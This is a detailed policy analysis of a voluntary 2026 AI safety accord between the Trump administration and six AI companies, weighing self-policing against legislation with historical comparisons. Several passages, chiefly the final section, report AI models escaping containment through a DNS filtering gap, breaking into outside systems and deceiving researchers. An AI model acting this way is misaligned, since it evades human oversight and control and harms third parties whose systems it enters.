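Zuckerberg's remark outside the White House that "this is a start" is close to Altman's, but the two men may have different plans in mind. Zuckerberg was talking about companies. More companies could sign, and the signatories could make further promises, without any new law. Guiducci asked Altman about governments, so "more" in Altman's reply most naturally means that governments should do something too.

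That reading depends on the question Altman was asked, because his answer does not mention governments or law. Amodei, who wants a federal regulator with power to block releases, also called the accord "a start". Three company leaders with different aims used almost the same phrase, and none of them committed to a particular next step by using it.

### What Altman did not specify

By 2 October, Altman had publicly supported safety cases before training, common tests, rapid incident reports and a federal framework. He did not say which of these the accord should lead to, or whether they should be laws, industry standards or further pledges.

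His most detailed later proposal came on 30 November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which he wrote with Brockman. They argue for continuing to build smarter AI while limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They use "superintelligence" in its usual sense of AI that surpasses humans, not in the Trump administration's sense. Constantin (2026) explained in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the laboratories would agree on a series of capability thresholds, and a developer would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each one. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew.

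OpenAI suggested perplexity as a shared measure of capability. Perplexity is a score for how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage piece by piece and gives a probability to each possible next piece. If p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ are the probabilities that it gave to the pieces that really came next, then

perplexity = exp( −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n )

A model that gives each correct piece of text a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options. If the probability improves to one in four, perplexity falls to 4, so a lower score is better. Perplexity takes little computation to measure, and the scores are hard to dispute when every company uses the same text. But it is a general score that does not directly show whether a model can break into a power company or help someone make a pathogen, which are among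 the dangers companies are supposed to watch for under the accord.

Altman did not tell Guiducci what event or finding would show that the accord was no longer enough. The November proposal partly answers this by saying that the first threshold should depend on models' capabilities and whether people can still monitor what they do. Altman has not named a trigger based on conduct, such as another break-in or a signatory's failure to appoint an auditor. The post also does not specify where to set the first limit. It says that society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence, but the agreement it proposes is between laboratories.

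**Who would enforce them.** Altman leaned towards an international inspector in October, according to Huxiu's *Sam Altman内部讨论超级智能治理三条路径 并称OpenAI不能主动失去竞争优势* (2026), which relayed a report in The Information. Two people with knowledge of a staff meeting said that he had discussed three options:

- a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civil nuclear sites;
- a merger of the main AI laboratories;
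- a single company so far ahead that it could stop its competitors.

Altman preferred the inspection body and rejected the dominant company. Developers would continue their research, but once a model reached a certain capability they would have to accept inspections and safety constraints. He also told staff that OpenAI must not fall behind in the meantime.

Altman made these remarks at an internal meeting, and anonymous sources relayed them to the public, so they don't amount to company policy. He also said more about inspection than punishment. The nuclear agency can report a violation, but it depends on governments and the Security Council to act on the report. Huxiu described a second, less ambitious project, a frontier AI standards body that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic hoped to launch at the end of 2026 or early in 2027. The companies were still arguing over whether it should test models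 itself or leave the testing to third parties. Constantin noted that the proposal of 30 November names nobody to check compliance and sets no consequence for a laboratory that breaks the rules.

Altman's answer about the accord gives no timing beyond "over time." That is hard to square with OpenAI's warning, in a policy statement before the signing, of "a closing window" for durable safeguards. At the October staff meeting, he reportedly hoped to settle on a direction within a year, which would mean choosing an approach by autumn 2027 and putting it into practice later. Anthropic has been more exact about its own next step. On 19 October, it gave itself until 15 January 2027 to write a policy framework on the speed of AI research and development.

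## The views on either side: self-policing is enough, or only law will do

Altman's phrase "over time" puts him between two groups with firmer views. The Trump administration and its allies in Congress think companies can check themselves and the accord is about as much oversight as the country needs. Critics think the public needs enforceable rules and that a voluntary text drafted by the industry can't replace them.

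### The administration's case

Basu reported that Trump presented the accord as proof that an industry divided over safety could still govern itself. Trump called it "morally binding", and CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* (2026) also quoted him in its headline as saying "It's almost like a constitution". He also saw "a lot of commonality" among the executives.

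The comparison with a constitution is partly right. Constitutions are often short and general, and people work out over years what they require, much as the signatories plan to do at their regular meetings. But a constitution also gives courts and legislatures the power to restrain officials who break it. Calling the accord "morally binding" means roughly that a company that breaks it faces its own directors and public opinion.

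House Speaker Mike Johnson, who announced the accord with Trump, described it more modestly, as "a statement of principles" that "sets forth expectations" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). Johnson said that people need to provide "oversight and transparency" and the company leaders would do so. He spoke hours before Trump posted the text, which contains much more about oversight than about transparency.

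Trump repeatedly cited economic growth. Rugaber and colleagues reported that he expected "unbelievable growth" from AI, and noted that spending on data centres and equipment had already sped up the economy and lifted the stock market. He also promised never to "stifle" a technology that he thinks will be bigger than the industrial revolution. If he is right about its size, even a rule that held back every new model for only six months would do a lot of harm, because it would also delay whatever medicines, products and wages those models would have brought.

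That is a good argument against slow or sweeping rules, but a weak one against legally requiring these companies to hire an auditor, whose fees would be tiny beside the hundreds of billions of dollars they are spending on infrastructure. The gains so far have also gone mainly to higher-income Americans, through the stock market boom, while many people near data centres worry about their electricity bills. Trump said the executives had agreed, again voluntarily, to give more money to local schools or take steps to reduce energy costs, and he predicted that data centres would become "very popular".

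He also gave China as a reason, saying the AI race would have a winner and a loser and no "second place". On this view, any rule that binds only American companies helps their Chinese rivals. But Trump also said the United States was "leading by a lot", and a country with a large lead has more room for caution than one that is barely ahead.

Trump argued that companies don't need a regulator to make them careful. "If something goes wrong, their companies are at stake," he said, as Scribner and colleagues reported, adding that the companies would be "policing each other". Jensen Huang of Nvidia, who sat beside Trump at the lunch, made a similar point: "Safety is how trust is earned." A hospital will not buy a model that might break into its records, so a developer that wants to sell to hospitals has to prevent that.

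Some evidence supports this. OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model the day before the signing, although no law obliged it to. Altman also said that OpenAI would delay selling shares on the stock market until it could "make confident safety decisions". That delay may have cost the company less than it seems because, as Basu noted, it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors, at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion.

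Yet before the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta already had strong commercial reasons to keep their agents out of other people's computers, and the agents got in anyway. A company can try hard out of self-interest and still fail. Its interest in preventing intrusions also competes with its interest in releasing a better model before a rival does.

There is a deeper problem with relying on what a company stands to lose: it can't lose more than it is worth, and a very bad accident could cost everyone else far more. Suppose a release would earn a company G in extra profit and carries a probability p of an accident that does harm H, and the company is worth W. Even if the accident would bankrupt it, a company that considers only its own money will go ahead when

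G > p × (H or W, whichever is smaller)

If we ignore the benefits to customers, the release is worthwhile for society only when the profit exceeds the expected harm (G > p × H). Suppose a company worth $1.4 trillion would make $50 billion from a release that has a one-in-a-hundred chance of causing $10 trillion of harm. The company's expected loss is 1% of its value, or $14 billion, so the release looks very profitable. Society's expected loss is $100 billion, twice the profit. These numbers are invented, and executives also care about things other than money, including their own safety. But the gap between the two expected losses grows with the size of the possible accident, so Trump's argument is much better for ordinary product failures than for catastrophes.

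Anthropic has already warned investors, in a leaked prospectus for its own share sale, that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The prospectus also set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion.

Vice President JD Vance defended the administration's general method, praising working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). The signatories similarly argued that a light touch was the best way to balance safety concerns with Trump's wish to accelerate AI (Benbrook, 2026, *Trump announces leadership of AI task force*).

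Cooperation makes practical sense because the companies know their models far better than any official does. A regulator that they treat as an opponent may learn only what the law forces them to disclose. But the same gap in knowledge leaves officials unable to tell whether the companies are cooperating. Officials could narrow the gap by hiring their own experts or requiring access, but requiring access would itself be regulation.

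David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, said that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety and argued that the accord was better than waiting for an international agreement. Shortly before the signing, Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, and 16 Senate colleagues had urged Trump to negotiate a formal agreement with China's president, Xi Jinping. It would have set guardrails and global standards for developing, testing and using frontier models, according to the committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*.

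Sacks has a point about speed, since treaties usually take years and the accord reportedly took days. But a treaty wasn't the only alternative, because Congress can pass a law for American companies without any other country's consent. Trump could also have done both, signing the accord on Tuesday and opening treaty talks with Xi on Wednesday.

### The promised overseers

Trump had promised a committee of about ten people and an official to oversee the accord. Scribner and colleagues reported that he expected to choose an "AI czar" within three or four days and wanted to consult Johnson and Senate Majority Leader John Thune about it.

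On Sunday 4 October, five days after the signing, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force". ABC News' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), an Associated Press report, put Clayton in charge and listed three other members:

- Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission;
- Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer;
- Scott Kupor, director of the Office of Personnel Management, which runs federal hiring.

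Benbrook, writing for CNN, described all four as the group's leaders. Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, added Vance and the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. All six are government officials. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

The timing suggests that the Force is what became of the committee and the czar, but its job is different. Trump said the Force would coordinate federal agencies' work on AI to keep the country in the lead. It would also protect Americans' interests and talk to consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, infrastructure providers and AI companies. Neither the Associated Press nor CNN reported that it would check whether the six companies were keeping their promises.

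Having the same officials promote and oversee a technology has a poor precedent. The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated civil nuclear power until Congress split the two jobs in 1974, partly because critics thought the commission favored promotion over regulation. If an audit found a fault that called for a long delay, the Force would have to weigh that delay against its stated purpose of keeping the country ahead.

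Trump has not publicly asked the Force to check up on the companies, but its membership is promising for that task. Ferguson's agency could act against a signatory that falsely claimed to have an independent auditor. Clayton used to chair the Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices what listed companies tell investors and whether their auditors are independent. The two probably know more than most officials about how companies get around such requirements. A group with direct access to the president can also get a chief executive's attention quickly, which many regulators cannot do. All of this depends on Trump wanting the Force to do the checking.

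### The case for law

Tom Wheeler, who chaired the Federal Communications Commission under President Barack Obama, raised one of the main objections in early October. In *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, Wheeler (2026) argued that the accord lets AI companies decide what their own oversight covers and how much of it there is. One example is Desai's case of a developer that agrees on a narrow assessment with the firm it hires.

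Wheeler had made a broader argument about the administration's earlier plan for national AI policy. "Power does not regulate itself," Wheeler wrote in *The empty national AI policy framework*, and the question was whether the people who hold that power or democratic institutions would write the rules. This objection would apply even to excellent company rules, because the public could not change them or vote out the people who wrote them. Brookings, the think tank that published both articles, disclosed beside the earlier one that its donors include Google, Amazon and Meta. Two of those companies signed the accord, so Wheeler's argument did not favor the institution's funders.

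The administration can reasonably reply that declining to regulate is also a democratic decision, since voters elected both Trump, who signed the accord, and the members of Congress who have chosen not to pass a stricter law. But that decision leaves the public with little say over what happens next, because Trump's signature gives him no power over the companies' choice of auditors, and the companies can hold their later meetings without any official present.

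Alex Pascal, executive director of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, wanted more than a stricter accord. Pascal told the Associated Press that the only way to reduce AI's risks and harms to Americans was "robust legal liability, regulation and fundamentally changing the race dynamics". In Pascal's view, those dynamics drive frontier developers to make unsafe decisions while the American people bear the consequences.

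Liability lets people who have been harmed sue for compensation, so a developer that expects to pay for break-ins has a reason to prevent them. Regulation applies before anyone is hurt, for instance by requiring a test before a release. Changing the race dynamics means reducing the pressure on a careful company to hurry because a careless one might get ahead. Pascal needs the last two because liability, like Trump's argument that companies have too much at stake, is limited by how much a company can lose. However clear the law is, a court can't collect $10 trillion from a company worth $1.4 trillion.

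Defenders of the accord would answer that each measure has drawbacks. Fear of lawsuits can keep useful products off the market as well as dangerous ones, and an American statute can't slow a laboratory in Beijing. Pascal's "only way" is also too strong, since a company can reduce risk voluntarily by holding back a model, as OpenAI did in September. It is more accurate to say that nobody can count on every company to do this every time.

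Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, questioned putting "so much faith in self-policing". Jia thought it crucial that the leading laboratories' intentions match the American public's interests, and pointed to the recent hacking incidents. As models improve, Jia said, "the consequences of such things are only going to get greater."

Jia's last remark explains why a system that has been tolerable so far might not stay that way. Suppose a company's controls fail once in every thousand long tasks its agents carry out. A failure by weak agents means a few hours of cleaning up someone's server, but the same failure rate could be disastrous if the agents can take over a company's whole network. Controls would have to improve at least as fast as the models just to keep the expected harm steady. The signatories have promised to update their standards as models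 advance, but not to slow development if the standards fall behind. Jia expressed doubt about self-policing but did not call for any particular law.

Campaigners objected that nobody can make a company comply. *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026), in the Pakistani newspaper The News International, reported safety advocates' view that "morally binding" is not the same as enforceable. It also noted that state and federal draft rules include both internal controls and outside auditors, so the dispute over those two measures is less about what companies should do than about whether anyone can compel them. *'As Dangerous As It Is Absurd'* (2026), from the progressive news site Common Dreams, took its title from a critic's harsher verdict on the accord.

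It is understandable to call companies judging their own work "absurd", but "dangerous" is harder to defend, because a weak promise seems unlikely to leave anyone less safe than no promise. It could do so only by taking the place of something stronger, and Basu did describe the accord as making industry self-regulation "Washington's response" to a run of alarming safety failures. But the accord's sentence about later laws counts against that concern, since supporters of a bill could quote it to the companies that signed.

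### Congress

Congress doesn't divide neatly along party lines. Johnson stood with Trump and the executives at the White House, and Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) summed up his position as a pledge of "steady hands" but no legislation. As Speaker, he largely decides which bills reach the House floor, so a bill with majority support can go a long time without a vote. Even if a bill passed both chambers, the president could still veto it.

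Two weeks earlier, on 15 September, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that Senators Josh Hawley, a conservative Republican from Missouri, and Richard Blumenthal, a liberal Democrat from Connecticut, were pressing congressional leaders to hold a vote on their AI bill. They were responding to the summer's alarms, as the accord did not yet exist. But their campaign shows that Trump's opponents were not the only ones who preferred law to promises.

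Gold (2026) reported on 6 October, in *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*, that Democrats were still demanding answers from the administration after the signing. The framework is probably a separate document, because the accord had been public on Trump's social network for a week by then. The dispute still bears on self-policing. If the administration is making other arrangements for AI in private, legislators can't judge whether the accord is its whole policy or only the part it has chosen to publish.

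### People who fit neither camp

Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, viewed the accord more sympathetically than Jia did. Narayanan told the Associated Press that the accord is intended to balance regulation with the freedom that innovation needs, and that innovation includes work on making models safer and more secure, as well as more capable.

Narayanan's argument for flexibility is better than most of the administration's. If Congress had passed a law in 2024 requiring a particular method for monitoring models, companies might still be spending money on that method in 2026, after researchers had found a better one. A careful legislature could avoid this by requiring a result, such as that agents not enter outside systems without permission, and leaving the method open. Narayanan's point is therefore a much stronger argument against detailed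 technical rules than against law in general. It also concerns the balance the accord is meant to strike, which the accord may not achieve.

An executive could sign the accord without thinking it was enough, as Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, evidently did. Just after signing, he said outside the White House that "the technology has very real risks" and that the mechanism for addressing them was "still under discussion". His proposal for a federal regulator puts him closer to Pascal than to Trump on enforcement.

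Amodei did not explain in those remarks why he had signed, but two reasons seem likely. The signatories were already doing some of what the accord requires, so signing demanded little of Anthropic. Refusing might have done the company more harm, since Amodei was already unpopular with many of Trump's supporters and his absence would have been conspicuous. Sceptics can fairly reply that a promise easy enough for everyone to sign will change little. Amodei could answer that he has given up nothing, because the accord does not stop Anthropic from supporting a stricter law.

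Other critics would keep the industry's proposals and add enforcement. At a G7 meeting earlier in 2026, AI company leaders asked governments to share some oversight responsibilities with them through a common framework for setting standards. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026), published on 1 July, recommended accepting the offer, provided that governments and civil society help write the standards and the standards are enforceable.

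American building rules work in a similar way. A private association, with engineers and manufacturers on its committees, writes the National Electrical Code and keeps it up to date. States and cities then adopt the code as law, and an electrician who ignores it can fail an inspection. Rules can therefore draw on industry expertise and still have legal force. The accord meets neither of the conditions that Brookings set. It even gives governments less to do than the companies had proposed at the G7, where they offered to share the work.

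### Where Altman stands

Altman agrees with the administration that the accord is worth having and that companies should start without waiting for Congress. He also shares its dislike of broad limits on access to AI, and would accept some misuse to get the benefits. His hope that the accord will have "some power between the companies" resembles Trump's claim that the companies will police each other. But the two disagree on whether this is enough. Altman wants consistent federal requirements and common international standards, while Trump has promised not to support guardrails and rejects global regulation. Altman also takes the possibility of catastrophe seriously, while Trump has treated the gravest warnings as a hoax.

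Altman agrees with the critics that the accord "has no real power" in the legal sense. He accepts Wheeler's principle that the public should have a say in the biggest decisions, and his call for pacing partly addresses Pascal's complaint about the race. But he thinks a promise can have social force without a penalty, and he treats the lack of enforcement as something to fix later, while the critics treat it as a reason to legislate now. Pascal also wants robust liability, but the measures Altman had publicly supported by the time of the interview, such as safety cases and incident reports, don't include it.

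These disagreements come down to four questions:

1. Do promises without penalties change what companies do? If they usually do, the administration's position is much stronger and Altman's "start" is a real one.
2. What would a law add to the accord? The critics need to show that a statute would prevent harm that the companies' own controls would miss, at a price worth paying.
3. Can companies and countries hold back together? Pascal's hope of changing the race and Altman's pacing both depend on rivals slowing down too.
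4. How has OpenAI acted when governments proposed rules? Altman's support for "more" is worth less if his company has resisted specific proposals.

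## Whether promises without penalties change what companies do

Altman conceded that the accord "has no real power" in some sense, but he thought that agreements of this kind have social force. For that to be true, a company that breaks its promise has to lose something even though it faces no penalty.

Let C be the cost of keeping a promise, L what the company would lose if outsiders learned that it had broken the promise, and d the probability that they would learn. A company that cares only about money keeps its word when

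C < d × L

Suppose an external audit costs $20 million a year, and customers worth $1 billion would leave a developer if they discovered it had no auditor. The company hires the auditor if it thinks the chance of discovery is above 2%. Now suppose the auditor finds a fault, and fixing it would delay a model at a cost of $5 billion. Keeping those customers would not justify the fix, even if they were certain to find out about the fault. The figures are invented, but the example suggests that social force works best on promises that are cheap to keep and easy to check. Most of the promises in the accord are cheap to keep, but very few are easy to check from outside.

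### Where social force could come from

Reputation is the most familiar source of pressure to keep a promise that carries no penalty. Customers, journalists and officials think less of a company that breaks its word, and some of them take their business elsewhere, but only if they know what the company did and have an alternative. They usually hear about a break-in eventually, because the victim has a reason to talk, but customers would object to a break-in whether or not the developer had signed anything. The accord could lead them to object earlier, when a company has no auditor but has not yet had an accident. For that to happen, somebody has to publish which companies have auditors.

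Altman expected the accord to have "some power between the companies". Rivals are well placed to put pressure on each other because they understand the technology, recruit from each other and would probably approach the same few audit firms. But they may be reluctant to do so. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have all disclosed that their models got out of test environments, so each has a reason to go easy on the other two. And if one signatory skips a check and releases its model a month sooner, the others may conclude that keeping the promise puts them at a disadvantage.

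Employees know more than any outsider, and they can quote a signed pledge to their managers. An earlier OpenAI promise shows the limits of this. In July 2023 the company said it would give 20% of the computing power it had secured to a team studying how to control AI much smarter than people. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing people familiar with the team, that it never received that share. Jan Leike, who had helped lead the team, resigned the same month and complained publicly that it had struggled to get computing power. The public learned of the problem about ten months after the promise, largely through people who were leaving.

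Staff who speak up also take a risk. Until that same month, OpenAI's exit agreements let it threaten to take away the shares of former employees who criticised it. The company dropped the terms after journalists published them, a small example of concern for reputation changing what a company does.

Investors can also press a company, and they have more direct power than customers because a company that needs to raise $30 billion has to answer their questions. But they need disclosures to base those questions on, and many would rather the company release its next model on time.

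### When a broken promise becomes deception

A voluntary promise can also have legal consequences if it misleads people. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive business practices under section 5 of the FTC Act. Under its 1983 policy, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and likely to affect their choices. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone.

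In 2011 the FTC accused Facebook, now Meta and one of the accord's signatories, of telling users that they could keep information private and then repeatedly letting others see it. Facebook settled and accepted an order governing its conduct. In 2019, years after the original promises, it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating that order. This kind of enforcement can therefore be powerful but slow.

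The accord would be an awkward basis for such a case. The FTC could show that "We have an independent auditor" was false, but "We will partner with an independent auditor" is a promise, which deceives mainly if the company never meant to keep it. That is hard to prove when the text sets no deadline. Desai pointed out that the accord does not define "independent", so a company could defend even a weak arrangement as its honest reading of the word.

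The agency would also have to be willing to bring the case. It is at least well informed, because its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, helps lead the Super Intelligence Force, which has since met the signatories.

Securities law protects investors in a similar way. Rule 10b-5, the main federal anti-fraud rule, forbids materially false statements in connection with buying or selling securities. Shareholders who sue under it must show that the company knew the statement was false or was reckless about its truth, and that the falsehood caused their loss. Companies selling new shares to the public face a stricter standard, because buyers can sue over a false statement in the registration documents without proving intent. That matters for Anthropic, which has prepared a prospectus, and would matter for OpenAI if it went ahead with its own sale.

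But courts give companies considerable leeway in general statements about their values. In 2017 the federal appeals court that covers California threw out a shareholder suit against Hewlett-Packard, whose chief executive had broken the ethics code that the company promoted. The court treated the code as a statement of aspirations, not a factual claim that everyone obeyed it. A judge could easily say the same of the accord's principle that every company is responsible for developing its technology safely.

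Deception law punishes false statements much more readily than silence, so a cautious lawyer will advise a company to say as little as possible about its auditor, its board committee and their findings. That leaves customers, rivals and investors with less information.

### History: the White House commitments of July 2023

AI companies had made safety pledges at the White House before the accord. In July 2023 seven of them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to President Joe Biden's administration. Eight more companies, including Nvidia, followed in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. Of the accord's six signatories, only xAI did not make the earlier commitments. Those commitments had no penalties either, and nobody set up a way to monitor them.

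*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) was the first comprehensive attempt to check whether companies had kept their commitments. The researchers broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text, and looked for documents in which each of the 16 companies showed that it had met each one. Two researchers separately scored each of the resulting 480 decisions and agreed on 75.6%, and the whole group discussed the rest. They counted only what companies had published about themselves by 31 December 2024, and ignored leaks and press reports.

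The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83.3%, ahead of Anthropic (80.0%), Google (76.7%) and Microsoft (73.3%). Meta scored 66.7% and Nvidia 50.0%, while Apple came last with 13.3%.

The companies did worst on protecting model weights, the billions of internal numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without its developer's safeguards. Eleven companies, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero, and the average was 17%. (The paper's results section gives 22.9%, but with eleven zeros and no full marks the average cannot be above 21%, so the 17% in its summary must be closer.) The average for rewarding outsiders who report flaws was also low, at 34.4%. The highest average, 92.2%, was for marking AI-generated audio and images, but it overstates the industry's performance because half of the companies made no such models and most of those got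 the points by default.

Several of the weakest individual results concern promises that resemble the accord's, or that the accord leaves out.

| Promise in 2023 | Companies that showed they had kept it | Nearest promise in the accord |
|---|---|---|
| Empower trust and safety teams | 2 of 16 (Google and Inflection) | Empower an internal team to check the controls |
| Have testers attack the model across every named risk | 2 of 16 (OpenAI and Anthropic) | Monitor areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats |
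| Share information with governments | 2 of 16 (OpenAI and Anthropic) | None |
| Run a programme to detect insider threats | 1 of 16 (Anthropic) | None |

The first row should worry anyone relying on the accord's internal teams. Every company in the study had promised to "empower" such staff, and Wang and colleagues required as proof only a named team and documents indicating that it had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks. Even OpenAI, the top scorer, did not earn the point. The accord also uses the word "empower" and defines it no more clearly.

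A company could keep its promise and still score low, because the researchers gave a zero whenever they could not find enough public evidence, and only one of the eight commitments was a promise to report publicly. A company might protect its model weights very well but prefer not to describe how. The researchers also gave credit for constructive steps even when a company's other conduct worked against the same goal. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety groups, although the encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse.

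A high score also proves less than it seems to, because the rubric measured whether companies had kept their promises and documented it, not whether their models were safe. OpenAI had the best record of documented compliance at the end of 2024, and 18 months later its agents were breaking into other organisations' computers.

The scores also can't show that the pledge changed anything, because the study has no baseline for what the same companies would have done without it. For example, all 16 companies reported what their models could do, but developers advertise that without any prompting from the White House. Wang and colleagues note that market forces clearly encourage such reporting.

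Members of the Frontier Model Forum scored higher than the other companies, which fits Altman's idea of pressure between companies. The Forum is an industry association for safety work that four of the companies founded in July 2023. Its six members averaged 74.4%, while the other ten companies averaged 40.7%. Members meet, publish joint technical reports and can see what the others are doing. But they are also the biggest developers, with the most staff to write safety documents and the most public attention. The Forum may have raised their scores, or it may have attracted companies that would have scored well anyway.

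The study recommended that future pledges be precise, be aimed at companies they suit, and be publicly verifiable. It suggested that each company report, six months after signing, what it had done about each commitment and whether its behaviour had changed. The accord has no such provision; if it did, the reports would be due at the end of March 2027.

### History: the Seoul commitments of May 2024

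The next big pledge was more specific. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and a few others, including Nvidia, joined later. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, setting out the level of risk it would consider intolerable. It also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that level.

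Companies did fairly well at keeping the promise to publish. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, counted 12 companies with published frontier safety policies by March 2025, including all six of the accord's signatories. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had already published versions of theirs before they signed in Seoul, so the pledge was not the reason for those. It seems to have had more influence on Meta and xAI, which had no such policy until they published one shortly before the Paris summit.

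xAI's was only a draft. The company said that it would publish a revised version within three months, missed its own date in May 2025 and produced the document in August. Watchdogs noticed within days, because there was a date and a document that should have been on xAI's website and wasn't. That is social force doing roughly what Altman described, although it took another three months to work.

The harder promises led to arguments that nobody could settle. Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March 2025 and published a safety report on it some weeks later. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking the spirit and letter of what it had agreed in Seoul, and Google replied that it was keeping its commitments. Companies had agreed in Seoul to be open about how they applied their frameworks, but the text set no deadline for a report on each model. They had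 also promised to stop if the risk became intolerable, but each company chose its own definition of intolerable, so an outsider would find it very hard to show that one had broken this promise.

### Chemicals and nuclear power

Other industries have run much longer experiments with self-policing. Two American ones began after disasters and turned out very differently.

In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The main trade association of US chemical makers responded a few years later with Responsible Care, a set of codes on safety, pollution and dealing with neighbours that every member had to adopt. During the programme's first decade, the association did not send outsiders to check compliance or expel companies for falling short.

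In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox used the federal inventory of toxic releases to compare the plants of the programme's members and non-members between 1987 and 1996, allowing for differences in size and type of business. The industry was getting cleaner overall, but members improved more slowly than non-members. Companies that polluted more than others in their line of business were also more likely to join. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to maintain without explicit sanctions, because a poor performer can benefit from the programme's reputation without doing what it requires.

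Pollution may be an unusually hard test, since much of the harm falls on other people. *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013), by Stephen Finger and Shanti Gamper-Rabindran, found that Responsible Care made accidents less likely. An explosion damages the company's own plant and injures its own workers, so self-interest also gave companies a reason to follow the codes. An AI agent's break-in falls somewhere between the two, because the victim is somebody else but the developer suffers lawsuits and bad publicity once people find out.

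King and Lenox could do their study only because a 1986 law, passed after the Bhopal disaster, required plants to report their toxic releases. Without those figures, the association could have pointed out that the industry was getting cleaner and credited its own programme.

The partial meltdown of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979 alarmed the nuclear industry. By the end of the year, the companies that ran American reactors had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and all of them joined. INPO sent teams that included engineers from other operators to inspect and grade each plant every year or two. *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees's study of the system, describes annual meetings where chief executives learned how each other's plants had scored, and the embarrassment a bad grade caused there. Emergency shutdowns, a common measure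 of how smoothly reactors are running, fell steeply during the 1980s.

Even in the nuclear industry, peer pressure had limits. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, but Philadelphia Electric, which ran the plant, did little in response until the federal regulator stepped in. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO then took its criticisms to the company's board, and the top executives soon left.

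INPO's record is also harder to interpret than Responsible Care's. Every nuclear operator belonged to INPO, so there were no non-members to compare them with. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission was tightening its rules in the same years, so some of the improvement is surely due to the regulator.

Even so, INPO had more influence for several reasons. It sent inspectors, while the chemical association largely took its members' word. A bad INPO grade could raise a company's insurance costs and was likely to draw the regulator's attention. The operators also believed that one more serious accident, anywhere, could end the whole industry, so each had a strong interest in the others' safety. They mostly sold electricity in separate territories, so sharing a safety lesson did not help a competitor.

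Promises need somebody outside the company to see the results and be able to act on them. That can be an inspector, an insurer or a regulator instead of the public. INPO, for example, kept its grades confidential.

Like INPO, the accord has an outside auditor, at least on paper, and regular meetings. A catastrophe at one AI company could also turn the public against all of them. But the auditor reports only to the company's own board, the signatories are fierce competitors, and the US has no AI regulator that can order a shutdown when a company ignores bad news. On those points the accord is closer to Responsible Care.

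### OpenAI's pause and the model it withheld

OpenAI made two costly safety decisions in the last days of September 2026, but the dates make it unlikely that the accord prompted both.

OpenAI had already slowed down once that summer, six weeks before the signing. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that on 18 August the company paused frontier training efforts and moved resources to safety after the escape that led to the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published that day, gave a second reason: early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in the company's own safety policy.

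The September pause followed another escape. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* recounts the events in OpenAI's incident report. On 20 September a research model in a restricted training environment found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that turns website names into network addresses. It used the gap to contact an outside chatbot for help with a research question. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and staff took about two and a half more hours to end the run by hand.

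OpenAI responded by suspending training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It said it would resume this work once it had validated its fixes and done more adversarial testing. It also abandoned the model that had escaped and planned a new training run with better alignment. TechSpot reported these steps on 27 September, two days before the signing.

News of the second decision came the next evening, US time. Geo News' *OpenAI scraps planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns* (2026) reported that internal tests had raised doubts about whether the model would stay within its authorised limits and report its own actions accurately. OpenAI told CTV News that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to *OpenAI scraps launch of latest model over security concerns* (Ha, 2026). *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied* (Gangwar, 2026) relayed a Wall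 Street Journal report that the model had tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and gone beyond the tasks they set it.

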